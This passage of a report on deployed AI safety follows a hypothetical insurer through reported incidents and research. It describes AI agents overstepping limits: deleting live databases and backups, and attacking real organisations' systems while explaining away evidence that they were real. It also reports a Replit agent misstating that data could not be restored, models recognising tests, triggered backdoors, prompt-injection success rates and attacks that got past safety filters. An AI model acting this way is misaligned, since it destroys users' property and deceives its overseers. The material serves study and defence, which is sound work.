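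Voroshilov concludes that deployment practice matters more than the choice of model. The experiment shows that the prompt mattered a great deal for one model, but it barely compares models, because the only other one tested was GPT-4o, in two runs that used the vague prompt and ended early. A stronger model might have refused to widen the search without clear limits, or it might have done the same. Voroshilov was also the only judge of the breaches, and sells advice on AI governance. Still, writing the conditions down took one sentence, and in further runs, software that restricted the agent's searches or checked each recipient prevented every improper email.

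The experiment also found a problem that no prompt would have fixed. Even when the instructions were clear and there was no pressure, a few recipients in each run had duplicate records that disagreed about their consent or investor status. The agent searched for the right people, but the firm couldn't have shown that it was allowed to contact these recipients.

### Agents that delete live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. During a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, the agent deleted his live database. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did, according to posts of his that LatestLY reproduced.

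Lemkin's instruction was clear, so it would be unfair to blame him for the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that it was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring data, and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Unlike Lemkin's written instruction, the separation doesn't depend on the agent's compliance.

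PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar accident in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its attached backups in nine seconds, with a single command to Railway, which hosted them. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a practice copy of the system, and had run into a credential that didn't match. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) says that it used an access token it found in an unrelated file, without stopping to ask.

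When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Such an explanation is also generated text, and is as unreliable as the Replit agent's claim about restoring data. The facts about the software are more reliable. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports Crane's complaints that Railway's interface did not require confirmation, that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and that the token's permissions were too broad.

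These cases show how such accidents happen, but not how often. Security vendors' incident counts don't help much in estimating the rate, because nobody has counted the tasks that went well and the vendors sell protection against such accidents. The counts are more useful for finding cases with first-hand accounts.

Developers' own tests come closer to giving a failure rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in browsers and workplace software, such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. These results are encouraging for a business that already uses Sol and knows how often it fails. But the overview gives no rate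 of destructive actions for either model, so other businesses cannot tell from it how often to expect them.

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 overreached in a business simulation by producing reasons for fixing prices with competitors, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Anthropic also gives an absolute rate of under 0.01% for Opus 5 in its own internal use. That rate counts attempts to get round restrictions, so it may not include an agent that deletes a database using a permission it really has.

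### Security tests with the internet left on

Anthropic made an operator's mistake of its own in 2026. It tests its models' hacking skills in exercises where the model has to find hidden information by breaking into a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that some of these exercises had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner, although the models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

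The models ran without the filters and monitoring that accompany Anthropic's released products, so the incidents don't show what a customer's deployed system would have done. But the models did have their safety training, so the incidents are relevant to how far a business can rely on that training after accidentally telling a model something false.

In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that account. It now also blames the models' biased reasoning, which led them to explain away signs that the internet was real, and their recklessness in pursuing the task. When researchers replayed parts of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, stronger hints that the systems were real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence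 was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped after working out that its target was real, but in most replays it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and assumed that this was allowed. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the mistake. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything. That seems reasonable for an insurer's assistant. The tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence is more worrying, because an employee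 who mistakes the live system for a test copy relies on the assistant to take such evidence seriously.

One remedy that takes almost no effort is to phrase limits as instructions rather than facts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write, for example, "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the stated fact turns out to be false, the model has no instruction against going online. The insurer's engineers could likewise write "do not issue payments during this test" instead of "payments are switched off". Anthropic also tells its partners to check before every evaluation that the test is isolated.

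### Whose mistake it was

The term "user error" can let designers off too lightly. After the PocketOS deletion, the blogger behind Rentier Digital's *An AI Deleted His Database in 9 Seconds* argued that Crane had skipped practices that have been standard for thirty years and had given an agent full power over live data. Crane put more weight on the vendors' design. They can both be right. A token with narrower permissions, backups stored elsewhere, or a confirmation step would each probably have prevented the loss or made it much smaller, and so would an agent that stopped when its credential failed. (Confirmation steps have limits of their own, because people who see many of them start to approve without reading.)

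To prevent another accident, it is more useful to ask which change would work even if somebody repeats the mistake than to ask who is legally liable for the damage. Telling people to be careful is a weak answer, because they will keep leaving tokens in the wrong files and misspelling their symptoms. As Bean and colleagues point out, doctors interview their patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. An assistant for the public likewise needs to be safe when customers' messages are incomplete or untidy.

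Blaming the design can also hide faults in the model. In its July report, Anthropic accepted responsibility for the faulty set-up and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The September investigation showed that this description was partly wrong. If the insurer's assistant cancels 200 live policies because an employee thought he was in the test copy, the insurer should separate the test and live systems. It should also replay the conversation with increasingly clear signs that the policies were live, to find out how much evidence the assistant needs before it stops.

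## When the data, the model or the setting changes

If an insurer measured its assistant's failure rate in May, the result applies to the customers, model and rules it had that month. By November, the company may be selling pet insurance, running a newer model and letting the assistant search its claims manuals. Each of these changes is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a developer trained a system, or a business tested it, and those in which people use it. After each shift, the insurer needs to know how much of its old evidence still applies.

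That depends on what changed. Suppose that input $x$ makes up a share $D(x)$ of the conversations, and that the model gives response $y$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x,c)$, where $c$ is the setting: the system prompt, documents, tools and any other agents. If $F(x)$ is the set of responses that break a requirement, the failure probability is

$$p=\sum_x D(x)\sum_{y\in F(x)}\pi(y\mid x,c)$$

Any of the four ingredients can change while the others stay the same:

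| What changes | Example at the insurer | What remains of an old test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, $D$ | A storm triples the number of claims | The rate for each familiar kind of conversation, which needs a new weight |
| Rules, $F$ | The insurer stops allowing a certain refund | The transcripts, which need new grades |
| Model, $\pi$ | The developer releases a new version | The questions, which the insurer has to ask again |
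| Setting, $c$ | The assistant gets access to an archive | The questions, plus new ones about the archive |

When the mix of inputs changes, a business can sometimes estimate the effect without running a new test. In the invented figures used earlier, 49,000 of the insurer's conversations each year involve claims documents, and one in 1,000 of these fails. If storms triple the number of these conversations, failures among them rise from 49 to 147, and the yearly total rises from just under 100 to just under 200. This estimate holds only if storm claims resemble the old ones. Adding pet insurance would require a new test, because none of the old conversations concerned a vet's bill. Adding a language would also require one. Anthropic's main tests of harmful requests, for example, cover seven languages but not Spanish.

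Moving from testing to real use is also a shift if the model can tell the two apart. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked in its models' internal activity for signs that they were making this distinction. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test in a way that affected a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Another model did the scoring, so these figures are rough. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or even in which direction. The complaint is fair, because nobody can correct a test result for an effect of unknown size and direction. The insurer can at least reduce the problem by testing with copies of real conversations.

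### Longer conversations

Many safety tests consist of one message and one answer, while a customer with a disputed claim may write twenty messages. Anthropic tests both, with a scripted user in the long conversations, where one bad answer fails the whole conversation. The table gives the pass rates for two recent models:

| Subject and model | Single message, API | Long conversation, API | Long conversation, claude.ai |
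|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety, Fable 5.1 | 99.90% | 84% | 100% |
| Child safety, Opus 5 | 100% | 86% | 99% |
| Election integrity, Opus 5 | 100% | 91% | 91% |

The extra chances to fail in a long conversation explain only a small part of the drop. If each answer about self-harm had an independent 99.30% chance of being acceptable, about 93% of ten-turn conversations would pass, and it would take about 73 turns for the pass rate to fall to 60%. On child safety, Opus 5 had no failures with single messages, so the same calculation would give 100%, not 86%. The later messages must be harder, either because the scripted user is steering towards harm or because the earlier turns make a bad answer more likely.

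Anthropic's reviewers reported that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 without some of the safeguards, sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. This was not pervasive, but it matters to an insurer whose customers may argue for an hour, because the assistant might correctly decline a refund in its second answer and grant it in its fifteenth.

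Anthropic's system prompt for claude.ai made a large difference on self-harm and child safety but none on elections. The insurer therefore can't assume that a prompt that works in short exchanges, or on one subject, will also work in long exchanges on another. It could learn more from its own records by grading a sample of conversations separately by length and checking whether answers after the tenth message fail more often than earlier ones.

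### Harmless documents

Many businesses connect their assistant to a collection of documents. When a customer asks a question, software searches the collection and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. It usually makes answers more accurate, but the resulting system may be unsafe even when the model and the documents are each safe on their own.

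An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested at Bloomberg whether supplying documents with a question changes how safely a model answers. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and used a classifier to judge the answers. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. For Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

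The search had found dangerous paragraphs for only 5.3% of the questions. Even when all five paragraphs were safe, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. GPT-4o did so 11.4% of the time, compared with 3.6% without documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Some models put harmless information to harmful use. One used a passage about police using GPS trackers to produce advice on evading pursuit. Others added dangerous details from their own training, even though the prompt told them to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources is too unlike the requests in safety training. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

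A later study makes the result look less general. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves so that search quality couldn't affect the outcome. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions with one of three sets of Wikipedia articles: one that included the answer, one on the same topic without the answer, or one picked at random. With the same-topic articles that lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe answers at about their original rate or below it, while Phi-4 got slightly worse and Qwen 2.5 clearly worse. Random articles made every model safer, so extra length alone doesn't seem to make models less safe.

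The two studies used different models, questions and judges, so they don't contradict each other outright. Together they suggest that the effect of harmless documents has to be measured for each model. Documents that contain the harmful answer are a more consistent danger. Llama 3.1 correctly answered 6.4% of the harmful questions without documents and 41.3% when one article contained the answer. For Ministral, the figures were 26.0% and 90.7%. (Some of these correct answers were mild enough that the judges didn't call them harmful.)

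An insurer probably has documents like that. Its manual for fraud investigators may explain how people stage collisions, which is appropriate for investigators, but a customer could use it to stage one. The simplest precaution is to keep the manual out of the documents that the customer assistant can search.

Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents but the least safe with relevant ones, so testing without documents could lead a buyer to choose the wrong model. A system can also look safe because its search is too poor to find a harmful answer, rather than because the model declines to give one. If an engineer later improves the search, the system loses that protection even though the model hasn't changed.

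### Fine-tuning on a business's own examples

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, often on a business's own examples, to teach it a house style or a specialised task. It changes the model's weights, which also encode its safety behaviour.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. No business would do that by accident, but training on a standard collection of harmless requests and helpful replies also raised the share of harmful answers in their test from under 6% to over 30%. The safety training of the time worked mainly through the opening words of a reply, and examples in which the assistant always complies make a compliant opening more likely.

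In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that called for AI to enslave humans, while none of the original model's were. The wider misbehaviour didn't appear when the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The apparent intent behind the examples therefore seems to matter, as well as their content.

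Few insurers will train a model on sabotaged code, but an insurer might train one on ten years of letters to customers, some of which may have misled people about what they could claim. Betley's experiment doesn't show how many such letters would do damage, but it is a reason to read the letters before training and to test the new model on other tasks as well as letter-writing.

In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

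More recently, Li and colleagues compared 32 open models, including several that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek's aim was to teach smaller models to reason, but the distilled models were consistently less safe than their base models. This shows that the problem persisted in models newer than GPT-3.5, and that training for an unrelated purpose can still cause it. The result doesn't give the insurer a failure rate, because distillation on this scale uses far more examples than most businesses have.

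After fine-tuning, the insurer should compare the old and new models prompt by prompt, because the safety behaviour can change while the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose each model fails on ten of 1,000 test prompts. If both fail on the same ten, the training probably had little effect on the safety behaviour. If the new model fails on a different ten, the behaviour has changed considerably.

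Compression can also change a model. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers may save money by storing the weights with less precision or removing some of them. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Junyuan Hong and colleagues found that models stored at four bits per weight largely kept their trustworthiness, while removing half of the weights significantly reduced it. The models are old, but the finding is a reason not to treat all forms of compression as equally safe.

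### Newer and more capable versions

A business that rents its model doesn't decide when new versions appear. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The insurer can stay on an old version for a while, but developers eventually withdraw old models.

Buyers may assume that a newer or more capable model will also be safer. Anthropic's July tests of prompt injection show why they shouldn't. In the browser test, professional attackers had planted instructions in 129 simulated environments, and each model faced ten attempts in each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards, together with the results of two other tests that use different attackers:

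| Model | Browser | Coding | Operating a computer by its screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0.45% | 0.82% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0.56% | 0.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0.31% | 2.25% |

Opus 4.8 is the oldest of the four models. Mythos 5 was much more capable, but browser attacks succeeded against it almost as often. Sonnet 5 was released three weeks after Mythos 5. Anthropic describes it as less capable than its Opus-class and Mythos-class models, but attacks on it succeeded about one-thirtieth as often. Opus 5 followed in July. It was more capable than Sonnet 5, but attacks on it succeeded four times as often.

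Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are closer than those rates suggest. About 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 12 against Sonnet 5, but they were spread across a similar number of environments, 11 for Opus 5 and nine for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 failed more often in each. The two models may therefore be about equally vulnerable to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Results from one kind of work also say little about another. Mythos 5 was the second most robust model in the coding test and the second least robust in the browser. A business that had tested it on code and then gave it a browser would have gone from fewer than one success in 200 attempts to nearly one in three. (With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, only two attacks in the whole browser test got through, both against Opus 4.8. These differences therefore matter most to businesses that build their own agents without such safeguards.)

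Even a single setting can make attacks more likely to succeed in one task and less likely in another. When Opus 4.8 reasoned before acting, attacks in the browser succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 17.8% when it didn't. In the coding test, reasoning cut the rate from 17.44% to 7.03%. An engineer who turned reasoning on for a browser agent because it helped with code might have made the agent considerably easier to attack.

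Safety can decline from one model version to the next, as it did on a test of ordinary harmful requests. On the API, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.33% of these requests, almost twice Mythos 5's 2.91%. The difference is larger than the noise in the test, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic says are the same underlying model, differed by only 0.15 percentage points. Most of the decline concerned illegal drugs, and Anthropic grades this test strictly. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 did as well as Fable 5. A business with a similar prompt might therefore have noticed no change, while one with a short prompt about insurance claims might have experienced the full decline.

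Overall scores can hide such changes. Opus 5 scored better than any earlier Claude model in Anthropic's automated alignment audit, but it ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5. An insurer whose requirements are mostly explicit constraints would care more about the second finding. Li and colleagues found that three open models released in the second half of 2025 were less safe than Llama 3.1 8B, which was more than a year old. They also found that newer Qwen and Mistral models were safer than their predecessors.

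A new version may also respond differently to the same instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises businesses to review system prompts written for earlier models and to repeat their tests of how much reasoning to allow. It warns that agents may ask for approvals they don't need. It also warns that the model sometimes stops before finishing a long task, and suggests adding an instruction to be persistent. Persisting is reasonable after a timeout, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had run into a credential that didn't match, and it should have stopped there. An operator that adds such an instruction should check that its agent still stops when it lacks permission.

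### One agent or a team of nine

Businesses increasingly divide a task among several agents. The insurer might have one agent read the invoice, another check the policy and a third make the payment, all running on a model it has already tested on its own. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five Claude models to study how this arrangement affects safety.

In one experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to meet the safety goal would bring the average cost to at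 least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up.

A single agent did the whole job in one condition, and in the other a manager agent split it into eight parts for eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, the team's programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

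Stronger models don't always make worse teams. In a second experiment, the agents built a news recommender and had to trade readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data or to fix a danger outside their own part. Across the five models, a single agent's sepsis score was 24 points higher than a team's. After they adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points.

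This evidence is good but not conclusive. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its labels. However, it had to support each label with a quotation. In the recommender experiment, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The basic team was also an extreme design, since its programmers couldn't message one another.

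Several obvious remedies proved unreliable, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work. This brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent for sepsis, but Opus 4.6 teams remained eight points below that level for the recommender.

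The teams did nothing wrong, since saving money was also a stated goal, so the study takes the single agent's choice as its standard. But if an operator had approved the single agent's balance between cost and safety, the team would give it a different balance that it hadn't asked for.

Developers' published tests don't yet fill this gap. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of its alignment assessment. According to the review, Opus 5 can pass on claims from the agents it directs without checking them, and the assessment included little coverage of teams of agents. Anthropic broadly agreed and plans to include such settings in future. In the insurer's case, the agent that makes payments might repeat a false statement from the agent that read the invoice. The insurer should therefore test the whole chain with invoices that contain false statements.

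### A rule that changes at midnight

The rules can change even when the customers, the model and the setting don't. The filters on Fable 5 blocked users from looking for security flaws in source code, but when Anthropic released Opus 5, it set that model's filters to allow this. Grading standards can change too. In a new test on political influence campaigns, Anthropic now counts partial help as harmful, so an answer that would once have passed can fail.

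Suppose the insurer covers burst pipes in homes that have stood empty for up to 60 days. On 1 December, it reduces the limit to 30 days for all new claims, but nobody updates the assistant's system prompt. That morning, a customer reports a burst pipe in a house that has been empty for 45 days. The assistant applies the old 60-day limit and pays the claim. It would have done the same in every test before the change, and every tester would have marked the answer correct.

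This is a safety failure by the definition used so far, because the payment is outside the terms of the policy, even though the model followed its instructions perfectly. If one conversation in 500 is about a home that has been empty for 30 to 60 days, the insurer will make about five wrong payments a day, or 2,000 a year, on top of the hundred failures it already expected. More safety training wouldn't prevent any of them, because a more reliable model would just apply the old rule more consistently.

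The insurer's first step is to update the system prompt, but the old rule may survive elsewhere. The archive may still contain last year's policy wording, which the search could give the model alongside the new limit. If the insurer fine-tuned the model on past decisions, one new sentence in the prompt has to outweigh many training examples of the old rule. Updating the prompt can also cause problems in conversations that began before midnight. With Fable 5.2, changing the system prompt of a stored conversation can make the service reject the next request, so Anthropic advises putting new instructions in the latest turn.

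The old tests are still useful here because the insurer can search its 30,000 test conversations for those the new rule affects. At a rate of one in 500, there should be about 60. The insurer can replay them with the new instructions on the afternoon before the change and grade the answers by the new rule. If all 60 answers are correct, the rule of three gives a failure rate below 5% for such claims, which could still mean 100 wrong payments a year. To get a tighter bound, the insurer would have to write more cases, and should include some about homes that have been empty for 29, 30 and 31 days.

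## More safety training and added filters

When tests reveal failures, the developer can train the model further, and the developer or the operator can add filters that check what the model reads, writes or does. Both measures can make failures much rarer but not impossible, because further training only shifts the probabilities of the model's outputs, and a filter is usually another trained model that also makes errors. Before paying for either, the insurer would want to know how many failures the measure prevents and how many honest customers it turns away.

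### Training a model to rank its instructions

The insurer's assistant reads text from several sources, which can contain conflicting instructions. For example, the system prompt forbids refunds outside the policy, but a customer asks for one, and a repair invoice contains a line ordering the assistant to approve the refund. OpenAI trains its models to settle such conflicts by giving priority to OpenAI's instructions, then the operator's, then the user's, and lastly any in the material the model's tools return, such as web pages and documents.

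Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn this ranking into an exact rule. Start with the set $A_0$ of all possible responses and go down the ranks. If $R_i$ is the set of responses that the $i$-th source allows, the set still open to the model after that source is

$$A_i=A_{i-1}\cap R_i$$

unless this would leave no response at all, in which case the model ignores the $i$-th source and $A_i=A_{i-1}$.

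A lower-ranked instruction applies only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked one. For example, the model will answer in Spanish if a customer asks, because no higher-ranked instruction forbids it, but it won't give the customer somebody else's address.

Training a model to follow the rule is harder than writing the rule down. The model may fail a test because the task was too difficult, and such a failure teaches it nothing about which instruction takes priority. A second model used as a grader may misjudge a subtle conflict between instructions and reward the wrong answer. The trained model may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up.

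OpenAI's dataset, released in March 2026, avoids these problems by using tasks simple enough for a short program to grade. The higher-ranked instruction might be to include the word "kiwi" or never to reveal a certain PIN. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden. For example, the prompt might include a password described as not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to repeat it.

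During training, a second model with no safety guardrails writes the conflicting messages, which are meant to make the first model break its instructions. The second model writes a message, receives the grading program's verdict and revises, up to a fixed number of tries. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to reward the first model for answers that withstand the final message. The second model never changes, but its messages get harder because the first model keeps improving.

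Guo and colleagues applied this to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Across 16 tests, the average share of answers that followed the higher-ranked instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system prompt included a written safety policy, unsafe behaviour on general safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The 0.7% figure may depend on the method of averaging, because the paper also reports an average safety score of 95.7% for the trained model, which would leave 4.3% unsafe.

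### How far the gains reach beyond the tests

The average of 94.1% combines some large gains with some small ones. The table gives the share of cases in which the model held to the right instructions:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions against the user's | 83% | 95% |
| OpenAI's instructions against the operator's | 86% | 86% |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's own fixed test | 44% | 100% |
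| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Live human attackers | 64% | 88% |

The improvement in the first row is good for operators. It can't come from memorising the training tasks, which involved kiwis and PINs, because training on them made the model better at following an operator's instructions in long, untidy conversations that no short program could grade.

The perfect score on prompt injection is less informative than it looks because the attacks in that test were fixed in advance. On the public test, which also includes hidden instructions, failures fell only from 12% to 9%.

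The tests with human attackers better show what happens when somebody keeps trying. OpenAI paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts, with a bounty for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the safety training and 11.7% after it, even though they made more attempts per task after it (about 52, up from 33). That two-thirds reduction is a real improvement, but much smaller than the safety tests suggest. OpenAI also trained a model to attack the finished one, and the attacker's success rate started low but rose as its training continued.

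The training also made the model's answers in ordinary chats less popular with graders, who preferred them to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%. Leaving out the tasks that penalise needless refusals would have raised the average safety score from 95.7% to 97.4% but lowered helpfulness on the same tests from 77% to 61%, so an operator who saw only the safety score would choose the worse model.

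GPT-5-Mini is small and no longer recent, so its percentages don't apply to the models an insurer would buy now, though the method's limits probably do. Ranking instructions helps when they conflict, but if the system prompt still contains last year's rule on empty houses, there is no conflict and the assistant will follow the outdated rule.

### Filters trained from written rules

A filter has a narrower task than the model it guards because it only has to determine whether to let something through. An input filter checks a customer's message or an invoice, an output filter checks the model's reply, and an action filter checks a proposed step, such as a payment, before any software carries it out.

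*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's best-known filters. The "constitution" in the title is a list of the kinds of content the filters should allow or block, not the long document about Claude's values. Language models use the list to write many artificial examples of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the filters on them. Anthropic also adds large pools of harmless text so that the filters learn not to block ordinary requests. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples, which is much quicker than collecting real ones.

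The filters in these studies block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would not block a refund outside the policy. To filter its assistant's advice, the insurer would need its own list, which might allow explanations of what an insurance policy covers but forbid telling someone who smells gas to stay indoors.

The 2025 system had one filter for inputs and another for outputs. It increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) aimed to make the system stronger while using less computation. Their filter reads the question and answer together as the model writes, and can stop the answer partway. They also split the filtering into two stages. The first uses little computation and checks everything, passing anything suspicious to a more accurate second stage. Many false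 alarms are acceptable in the first stage because each one leads to a second check rather than an immediate refusal.

They compared four designs. A serious weakness here means an attack that worked on more than five of eight target questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's:

| Design | Computation, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
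|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for question and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, the first reading internal activity | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in computation. The new designs don't explain most of the drop in refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report, from 0.38% in 2025 to a final 0.05%. Their own version of the old design, shown in the first row, already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

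The evidence on robustness is also thinner than it looks in the table. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the last design and found one serious weakness. If they had found weaknesses at the same rate as in the first design, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The bounties and questions also changed between some of the tests. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find attacks on the two-stage design in the third row that worked across the whole set of questions.

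According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic has built an automated system that tests its filters against biological weapons by attacking them. The goal was to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, and Anthropic marked this goal as completed in October 2026. The system makes it practical to retest a filter after every update, though outsiders can automate their attacks too.

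For the insurer, refusing 0.05% of a million conversations a year would mean 500 interruptions, and refusing 0.38% would mean 3,800. Anthropic's rates are per query, so with ten queries in a conversation the numbers could be up to ten times as high. Suppose the insurer's own filter catches 90 of the assistant's 100 yearly failures and wrongly stops 500 honest conversations. It then interrupts between five and six honest customers for each failure it catches. That is worthwhile if the failures are dangerous advice about gas, but not if they are small misstatements about a discount.

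An operator can make this choice only for filters it controls. Anthropic gave the filters on Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, and expects them to block some harmless uses. They cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's filters did at launch but trigger more often than those on Opus 5. The settings are based on the worst that any user might do, and a business whose customers ask only about car insurance gets the same ones as everyone else.

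### Filters that read a model's internal activity

The cheap first stage in the last design is a probe, a filter that reads the numbers a model computes while it processes text. For each token, the probe takes those numbers, $\psi$, and works out

$$p(\text{harmful})=\sigma(W^{\top}\psi+b)$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from zero to one. The model has already computed $\psi$, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate model as a filter takes about 8 billion.

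Each example used to train a probe has a single label for the whole conversation, but the probe has to score every token. Many harmful conversations start harmlessly, so penalising the probe for low scores on those openings would train it to flag harmless text. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to errors where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one alarming word wouldn't trigger it.

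On about 7,000 saved conversations from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a filter built from a full language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two filters that read text. The probe's scores also matched a text filter's scores less closely than two text filters' scores matched each other. This suggests the probe detects something the text filters miss, though all of them learned from much the same examples.

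Other ways of reading internal activity are less mature. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons in open models to detect harmful text, without any training. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that translates internal activity into sentences. One model describes the activity, a second tries to rebuild the activity from that description, and training rewards both when the copy is close. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. However, training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so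 a description may read well and still be wrong.

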